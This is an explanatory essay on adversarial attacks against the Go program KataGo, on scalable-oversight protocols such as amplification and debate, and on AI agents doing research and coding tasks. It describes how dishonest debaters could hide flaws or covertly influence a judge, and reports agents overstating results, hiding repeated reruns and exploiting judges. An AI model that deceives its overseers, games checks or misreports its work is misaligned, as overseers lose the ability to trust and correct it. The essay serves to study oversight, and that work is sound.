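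In the attack, the adversary first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain that eventually connects to itself in a loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. Finally, it fills the loop's remaining liberties and captures it. In a typical game, the adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the loop just before move 189, and Wang and colleagues think a person with a few months' experience might find the moves to do so. The simplest defense is usually to capture the small group inside.

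KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts a chain's liberties by passing information along the chain, and has no way to detect when that information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the chain as very safe. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the loop itself is the cause. Changing one stone to break the loop, while leaving the state of the game almost the same, greatly changed the evaluations of many KataGo networks. This does not establish that repeated counting is the mechanism.

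The adversary ranked as a novice on a public Go server, and a novice among the researchers beat it. Winning is not transitive here, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and human beginners can beat the adversary.

More search reduces KataGo's losses but does not eliminate them. The adversary's win rate fell to 72 percent when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on ten positions from games it had lost, each taken at its last chance to win, and with 500,000 visits it found a correct move in eight. But adversaries that trained against longer searches learned to set traps further ahead. In five positions from games where KataGo had used a million visits, it did not find a winning move even with a billion.

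A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program on the same server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Other players have used the attack to beat several other leading Go programs, so it does not depend on one network or on access to its predictions.

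Here KataGo misjudges a local question that has an exact answer. Whether the surrounded loop can escape depends on its liberties and the stones around it, and a person can check by counting. KataGo even receives liberty counts from a hard-coded routine. The failure also involves a distribution shift, which the opponent causes on purpose.

### Three defenses

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to train on the new cases. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two forms of this remedy and a change of network design. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defense that stops only old attacks gives little protection against an opponent who can adapt.

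The first defense was already part of KataGo's official training. Since December 2022, a small share of its practice games (0.08 percent at first, later a few tenths of a percent) has started from positions with loops, many of them chosen by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search, but after further training it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

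Tseng and colleagues found that another year of this training did not close the gap, and they found a new kind of attack against the December 2023 network. In this attack, KataGo sacrifices two stones to set up the recapture of one, but superko forbids this, and a dead enemy group then comes back to life. The network receives information about which moves superko forbids, and the sacrifice would not have helped KataGo even without that rule.

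The second defense trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against, but it lost far more often to new adversaries. It was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of its games against the original network.

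For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it from scratch until it was roughly as strong as top human players. It still evaluated loops incorrectly, and the original adversary, which had not been trained against the new network, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits.

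| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 (two-stone attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (loop attack) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (loop attack) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds (final adversary) | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds (separately trained adversary) | 512 | 81% | 5% |
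| Vision transformer (loop attack) | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is high because the transformer had relatively little training and the adversary's total includes the earlier program it started from.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4 percent of games when the defended program searched 4,096 positions, and none of the new win rates at high visit counts matches the original 97 percent. Wang and colleagues had earlier thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit. But after nine rounds, the program still handled new variations of the loop poorly, even though humans find them about equally easy to defend against.

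The transformer result suggests that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think a more likely cause is practice against an identical opponent, since neither side has much reason to explore these positions. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

Tseng and colleagues cite another group's design, ResTNet, a 2024 program that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It was stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and did better on a set of loop positions, but was still vulnerable. They also propose training against a varied population of opponents, letting the program keep learning while opponents probe it, and looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them in the nine-round experiment.

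Hard-coding has worked for some other weaknesses. Go programs often misread ladders, which are long chases across the board where each side has only one sensible move. KataGo now uses a separate routine to read them. An exact routine for loops might work the same way, but Wang and colleagues point out that someone has to know about a weakness before hard-coding a fix.

### When rarity is a good enough answer

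Loops of this kind are very rare in normal play. People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. One could reasonably argue that a mistake in positions that almost never occur does not matter much.

Whether this is right depends on who chooses the positions. Average-case competence is how well a program does on the positions that normally arise:

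average error rate = Σ p(x) · e(x)

where p(x) is how often position x comes up and e(x) is the program's chance of getting it wrong. Worst-case competence is how well it does on the most difficult positions that an opponent can bring about. Suppose that loops decided one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo lost all of those games. Its win rate would fall by 0.01 percentage points. Against an adversary that builds a loop in every game, the same program lost 97 percent of the time. Nothing about e(x) had to change, only p(x).

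Ordinary testing provides little evidence about the second figure. If a program plays 3,000 games without a certain failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that the failure occurs in fewer than one game in a thousand. That conclusion holds only for games from the same source as the test games, so it doesn't cover games against an opponent who looks for the failure.

An opponent gains nothing by choosing a strange position within the endgames that an exact solver can prove. The opponent can steer toward positions that the solver cannot handle, such as complicated kos, but the solver can then report that it has no proof. KataGo, by contrast, predicted almost certain victory in the games it was about to lose, so its predictions gave users no warning.

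Because the program rarely fails in ordinary play, it is reliable enough to review an amateur's games or serve as a practice partner. In these uses, nobody benefits from misleading it and a mistake does little harm. It is not reliable enough to play for prizes or rankings, since the attack is public and a person can learn it, or to analyze positions built to be difficult, such as Berlekamp and Wolfe's endgames.

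Wang and colleagues warn about similar failures in autonomous vehicles and automated trading. Most road users don't want to cause a crash, so the risk from autonomous vehicles depends on how often they make errors and how much harm each error does. With enough vehicles on the road, even a one-in-a-million error will happen regularly, and each one may be serious. A trading program faces competitors who profit from finding its mistakes, so a rare weakness may not stay rare. A low error rate on past data is much less reassuring for trading than for vehicles, because the data came from competitors who had not yet looked for the weakness.

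## Overseeing AI by splitting questions into parts a person can check

Exact solvers could expose KataGo's errors because the test positions had known answers. Much of what people now ask of AI systems, such as rewriting a large program or carrying out a research project, has no answer key, and the output is often too long to check in full. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. Several proposals resemble decomposition search. They split a question until each part is small enough for a person to judge, then combine the judgments.

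### Factored cognition, amplification and debate

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into simpler problems, then splitting those in turn. *Factored Cognition*, an online series about the idea, lists iterated amplification and debate as two proposals for AI oversight that use it. Both rest on the hypothesis, described in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), that much of what an AI model knows has a supporting argument in which a person can understand every step, even if the whole argument is far too long for anyone to read.

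In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and others proposed in 2018, a person splits a question, gives the subquestions to copies of a model, and combines their answers. The person and the copies together can answer harder questions than one copy can alone. Developers then train the model to give the combined answers directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. The method requires that the person split questions and combine answers correctly, and that the model can answer every subquestion. A wrong subanswer can end up in the training data for the next round.

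In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one system has written a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that uses a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

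The judge in a debate has less to do than the person who combines the answers in amplification, because the dispute follows a single path to one small question. But the opponent has to find a path that leads to a flaw. The original debate paper, also from 2018, proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class that appears in Wolfe's theorem on Go endgames.

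Both methods also depend on the person who checks the parts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that current proposals assume one person can judge each subquestion clearly and correctly.

### How errors compound

If an answer is right only when all of its parts are right, small error rates add up quickly. With 100 independent parts that are each 99 percent reliable, the chance that all of them are right is

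0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To raise this to 95 percent, each part would have to be about 99.95 percent reliable, or wrong once in 2,000 times.

How often the whole answer is right depends heavily on whether the parts fail in the same cases. If 100 parts all fail in the same 1 percent of cases, the whole answer is right 99 percent of the time. If each part fails in a different 1 percent, every answer contains an error.

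Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in debates between people about physics questions. They wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each reached about 30 steps before it was half complete. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step, which they think is probably unreasonable.

Adding checks makes a person more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyze this tradeoff for a person who questions one AI system and rejects its claim as soon as a check fails. Suppose the AI claims that a large conference schedule meets every requirement, but the schedule breaks 5 percent of them. Sixty random checks would find a problem about 95 percent of the time. But if the person wrongly sees a problem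 in 1 percent of checks, a perfect schedule would pass all sixty only about 55 percent of the time.

For some claims, a test can make one error visible in many places. One can check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B by picking a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so five such tests all miss the error at most 1 time in 32. Zhang and colleagues use a matrix product to show that several small checks can meet error targets that one large check cannot, though they had to assume figures for how demanding each check is. The random test works because every entry of C affects the result in a known way, and no comparable test exists for something like a stack of research papers.

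### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can build a long argument containing a wrong step that nobody can find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

One example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But reliably picking the false one, here and each time the dishonest debater splits a range again, would amount to factoring the number. Almost every small range that the judge checks contains no factor, just as the dishonest debater claims.

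Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than following the proof behind the quick test, so failing to find a mistake in the dishonest argument is weaker evidence that the argument is correct. They were more worried about their physics questions. They could apparently build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, and saw no way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

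They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that has about a 50 percent chance of being true, and claim both of the following:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. If A is true, the "if" claim is false. If A is false, the "if" claim counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met, and the false claim is that A is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and a debater who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which. The dishonest debater can split both claims again in the same way. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, and exactly one of them is false.

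The combination rule in this argument is sound, since the steps would imply F if they were all true. Local correctness fails at only one of the 1,024 steps. A judge who checks ten random steps will find the error about 1 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the judge will find no errors, just as in an honest argument of the same length.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can support an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. That requires the argument to be small, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They think amplification may have the same problem, because a person could split a question into subquestions the model cannot answer, and might not notice without examining every branch.

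### Prover-estimator debate

A 2024 protocol avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. This gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, that nobody has to produce the parts not in dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion and change what the second debater has to do.

The first debater, the prover, is called Alice, and the second, the estimator, is called Bob. Alice begins by answering the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true. Each round then works as follows:

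1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. These imply a new probability for the current claim. Alice gains points if it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
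4. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30 percent chance and Alice says this is too low. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 80 percent, Alice gains half a point on average, multiplied by the weight of that round. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces the new probability.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of *q* subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, he can give each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 1/*q*. If Alice does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1/*q*². Alice therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

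Bob could use the same tactic to defeat a true claim. Suppose the claim depends on 100 subclaims, all true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. If he were right, the overall claim would be false, but each subclaim would still have a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice can therefore show that he is off by only one percentage point on any subclaim, even though he is completely wrong about the overall claim.

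Honest provers therefore need splits that are stable. Let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, *z′* a randomly altered set of answers, and *M* the aggregator, the debate theorists' term for the combination rule. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0,

P(*z′ᵢ* ≠ *zᵢ*) ≤ ε for every *i* implies P(*M*(*z′*) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ ρε.

If each subanswer has at most an ε chance of changing, the overall answer has at most a ρε chance of changing. The claim with 100 necessary subclaims has ρ = 100, because a 1 percent chance of change in each subclaim can make the whole claim certain to be false.

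A claim that depends on a majority can be much more stable. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority takes errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. If a random quarter of the favorable studies are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the favorable studies always lose their majority. The split therefore has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

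Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before. If Bob starts with a wrong probability, a later estimate or the person's final judgment exposes the error, and because later rounds count more, Alice then gains more than any amount she lost earlier.

If the split is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim, an honest Alice earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) over *d* levels, whatever Bob does. If the split is unstable, an honest Alice may lose while defending a true claim. Instability does not help a dishonest Alice, because for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits Alice's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions Alice answers correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

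That safety guarantee is an average over many questions, so the right side may still lose on some of them. Bob's strategy also has to fit Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice. Their bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each split must produce only a few.

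The July 2026 version also corrects a mistake in the main theorem. The mistake concerned how errors in the parts can combine, which is also the hardest thing for a judge to see. The original definition of stability used changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), while the corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim taken alone). In Bob's tactic against the 100 subclaims, each marginal probability is off by only 1 percent, but if 99 of the subclaims turn out to be true, the last one is certainly false. Small marginal errors can thus hide a large conditional one, so the corrected definition, which limits the damage from all small marginal errors, is more demanding.

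### Catching a lie by checking at random

Three of the coauthors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. In October 2026 they and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again splits a claim into subclaims, but now she also states whether each one is true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim, until a person judges the last one.

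Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so Alice has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random catches a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. If Alice instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the outcome, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

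Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subanswers that would change the overall answer if they were all wrong. Give each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible total:

ρ = min Σ *tᵢ*

With 66 supporting papers, each sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. Giving each supporting paper a weight of 1/17 makes the total 66/17, or about 3.9. In the general case, where two thirds of the papers are supporting, the total is exactly 4. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. This measure is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

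Bob also uses the weights, picking subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. If Alice's overall answer is wrong, the false subanswers form a sensitive block, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend that false answer in the next round, and the same argument applies. After *d* levels, Bob has caught Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

Repeating the debate about ρ^*d* times therefore gives a good chance of catching a lie, while examining every branch takes *q*^*d* judgments. With three levels and 99 subclaims at each split, the difference depends entirely on how the subclaims combine:

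| When the claim counts as true | ρ | ρ³ | Every branch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most subclaims are true, and Alice says two thirds are | 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
| Most subclaims are true, and Alice says 50 are | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| All 99 subclaims are true | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

The figures for ρ³ show only roughly how many debates are needed to catch a lie. In the first row, 64 repetitions would catch a lie at least 63 percent of the time, and about 190 would catch it 95 percent of the time. In the last row, random checking saves nothing.

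Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol gives its guarantee for every individual question. Each debater can also follow the honest strategy without adapting to the other. Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaim is false. The protocol handles obfuscation by disallowing any argument so sensitive that one hidden error can overturn it. As a result, an honest Alice also loses if her only argument for a true claim is too sensitive.

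Mathematical proofs usually have this form, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. No one yet knows how many questions fall neatly into one of these two groups.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Whichever of the 66 papers a checker favors, the 17 least likely to be checked receive at most 17/66 of the attention, and the lies could be there. The same reasoning carries over to a tree of arguments with sensitivity at least ρ at each of its *d* levels. A checker who wants an error rate of at most ε needs at least

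(1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*

judgments, provided that all the final questions are different. For ρ^*d* = 64 and an error rate of 5 percent, that is at least 58. Doing better would require knowing something about how the judgments come about, as the matrix test exploits the rules of arithmetic. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, though they leave open whether other assumptions could help.

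### Experiments with people and models

The theorems assume a suitable split and a reliable judge. Experiments testing whether people and models can supply them have had mixed results.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested splitting questions into subtasks, using the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was least confident. The model divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. People answered the roughly one-fifth of subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 80 percent, and the model combined the results into a final answer.

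| Type of question | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Long texts (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Expert questions in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions across eight datasets. The participants were not experts, and a stronger model might split the questions better. The gain on long texts is weak evidence about human judgment, since the model passed only 0.5 percent of those subtasks to people. The gain on fact lookup is more relevant to oversight because people received nearly half of those subtasks.

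The most informative failure was on deception, where participants had to judge whether an AI system was acting suspiciously in a conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about suspicious behavior. Every subtask could have had a correct answer without helping anyone detect deception. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to consider the purpose of the evaluation when it splits a question.

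Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges detected some invalid arguments, but their verdicts varied widely even on individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Xu and colleagues, however, cite as an early success a 2021 project that summarized whole books by summarizing parts and then combining the summaries. A few weak passages need not ruin a book summary the way one bad step can ruin an argument.

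According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), subtasks can be too vague or lose necessary context, and it is an open question which tasks benefit from splitting.

Experiments on debate often use short exchanges instead of the full recursive protocols. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews the main results. In early experiments, short debates about long texts did not improve the accuracy of judges who lacked full access to the text. In a later experiment, the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see, and the judges did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser who argued for one answer. This is some evidence that an opponent helps expose hidden flaws.

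More recent work uses debate to train models. According to the same review, training with a weaker model as the judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment, debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

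Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The questioner rejected most answers when the other model had instructions to defend a wrong one. Because no people took part, these results do not show how reliably a person could do the checking.

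None of these experiments measured ρ for the arguments that people or models produce. Measuring it would show whether realistic debates are closer to the first row of the cost table or the last. Researchers could start with questions with known answers, have a model split them, and record how often one or two wrong subanswers change the conclusion.

### Comparing subquestions with Go regions

Comparing the Go solvers with debate is useful because both methods need the same four conditions but meet them differently. The researchers who built the solvers did not propose them as a model for AI oversight, and the debate theorists do not rely on Go.

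In Go, decomposition search establishes local correctness by searching every region exhaustively. In debate, the judge examines only one final subclaim each time, and a penalty for lying is supposed to make the others trustworthy. Confidence in those other subclaims therefore depends on evidence about the debaters' incentives.

In Go, a subproblem is closed when its surrounding walls are safe and there is no ko. A subclaim in a debate can be harder to isolate because its meaning can depend on what the debaters say elsewhere. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They address this by questioning a saved copy of the debater that does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute. This fixes the meaning before anyone knows which meaning would help, much as a relevance zone fixes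 which stones a proof in Go depends on. They also found that a debater may know that two claims cannot both be true without knowing which is false, so Barnes and Christiano let the answer to one claim depend on the other.

The Go solver meets the goal-match condition because it works out the full value of each region, which is what the total depends on. The gardening subtasks failed this condition completely. Goal match can also fail in a subtler way, even when the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can choose among equally successful arguments to convey extra information to the judge. In their model, the amount of extra information can grow with the number of rounds even if each report is nearly accurate. This does not matter if oversight is only meant to get the right verdict, but it does if oversight is also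 meant to keep the AI system from influencing the judge's other decisions.

The rule for combining independent Go regions is a theorem, whereas debate theory assumes that there is a rule that gives the right answer whenever the subanswers are right, and that people can easily recognize a valid split. These assumptions are reasonable for a majority vote or a logical proof, but much less so for a judgment about whether an AI system is safe, which may rest on many partly uncertain findings. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all suggest a system is not secretly pursuing its own aims, but share an unnoticed assumption. Suppose each paper's test would miss such a system half the time. If the misses were independent, all ten tests would miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if the shared assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, and all ten tests miss the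 system when it is, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols do not handle such correlations well enough.

Sensitivity also applies to Go. Suppose a program has values for 29 independent regions, and each may be one point too favorable to White. If White has an apparent lead of half a point, one wrong value reverses the result, so ρ is 29. Reversing an apparent lead of nine and a half points takes ten wrong values, and ρ falls to 2.9. Berlekamp and Wolfe's half-point problems are about as fragile as an argument can be, and decomposition search can solve them only because it does not make local errors. Hanner's error bound does not cover such errors, because it assumes the regions' values are correct.

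### Where the comparison breaks down

People cannot match that reliability. A majority vote can reduce random mistakes. If five independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority will be right 94 percent of the time. But if the judges share a misconception, they will all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to make this worse, because a system that learns from human approval will keep the errors that people tend to miss. Li and colleagues treat the person's judgment as the correct answer to each final question, so their theorem guarantees agreement with what the person would say, even if the person is wrong.

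Many subclaims also have no exact value, unlike a corridor on a Go board, whose worth is a definite number even when it differs from another's by only 1/32 of a point. For example, there is no agreed scale for how much one experiment reveals about a different AI system, and experts may disagree about the answer. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting can still help if the remaining questions are easier to judge than the original one, but it is not yet known whether this holds for AI safety research. Barnes and Christiano made some progress by asking judges which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true. This avoids some disputes about wording, but the better answer can still be wrong.

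Finally, the party whose claim is being checked chooses how to split it. On a Go board, the safe stones determine the regions, and the solver gains nothing by drawing them differently. A hand-drawn region that leaves out the opponent's best move is usually an honest mistake. A debater, however, has a reason to leave out the subclaim most likely to fail, just as KataGo's adversary sought out positions that KataGo evaluated wrongly. The protocol by Li and colleagues guards against this for any split Alice might choose, as long as the split's combination rule is valid. Someone still has to confirm that the subclaims, if true, would settle the original question, because random checks of the subclaims cannot show this.

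## AI agents on tasks with an automatic check and on open-ended work

AI agents are language models that use tools to carry out many steps on their own. Developers can train and test them most easily on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing a proof that a proof checker accepts or software that passes a set of tests. A person has to judge open-ended work, such as a research paper. An agent's success on automatically graded tasks is evidence that it can do open-ended work only if the skill carries over.

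### Where success carries over

In mathematics, AI has moved beyond problems with known answers. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. That rate is useful when proofs can be checked automatically, because a program can reject failed proofs without anyone reading them. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

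Agents can also rebuild software from a finished program. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026. An agent receives a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The documentation leaves out some of the required behavior, so four leading agents spent 23 to 34 percent of their actions experimenting with the original. The task has many unstated requirements but is still closed, because the original program defines what the copy should do. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) reports that hobbyists now use AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games, which used to take volunteer teams years.

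Agents also do well on some research tasks if people have already chosen the measure of success. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark from Berkeley. Its creators deleted the key code from the software behind 48 published papers and asked agents to write something better. With five hours and no internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra beat it on 22. The models may have seen some of the papers in training, so the benchmark is not a clean test of invention.

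The best evidence that gains can extend beyond the automatic check comes from AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, and had them find training methods that reduced the misbehavior while largely preserving the model's abilities. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. But all these tests measure misbehavior that people already know how to define, and Chen and colleagues distinguish this work from alignment problems that are hard to supervise.

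### Two attempts at original research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two unpublished papers so that the agents could not look up the answers. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tabular data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

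The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the persona project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up promising hypotheses after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. Across fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

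Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Still, a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. A similar agent with an older model had earlier built and released an iPhone app on its own, so the setup can work for a long engineering project.

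*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a numerically scored test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

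On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training slower. Epoch put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for the slowdown. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them. Both reports also presented methods based on existing work as new.

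Epoch's task had an automatic score, so the lack of a check cannot explain the poor results. The task was still open-ended because nobody told the agents which idea to try.

### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

Software allows a closer comparison because people can review the same code that automatic tests check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) fixes the problem. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The maintainers did not know who or what had written the patches. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

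Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also showed them human patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these. METR then divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, approval was on average 24 percentage points below the test score.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches correspond to different conditions. Some patches passed the tests without solving the problem, so local correctness failed. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, which is a failure of closure because the right patch depended on code that the tests did not cover. A third group was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so these patches met the goal that the tests measured but not the maintainers' goal. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do,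 since the agents had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

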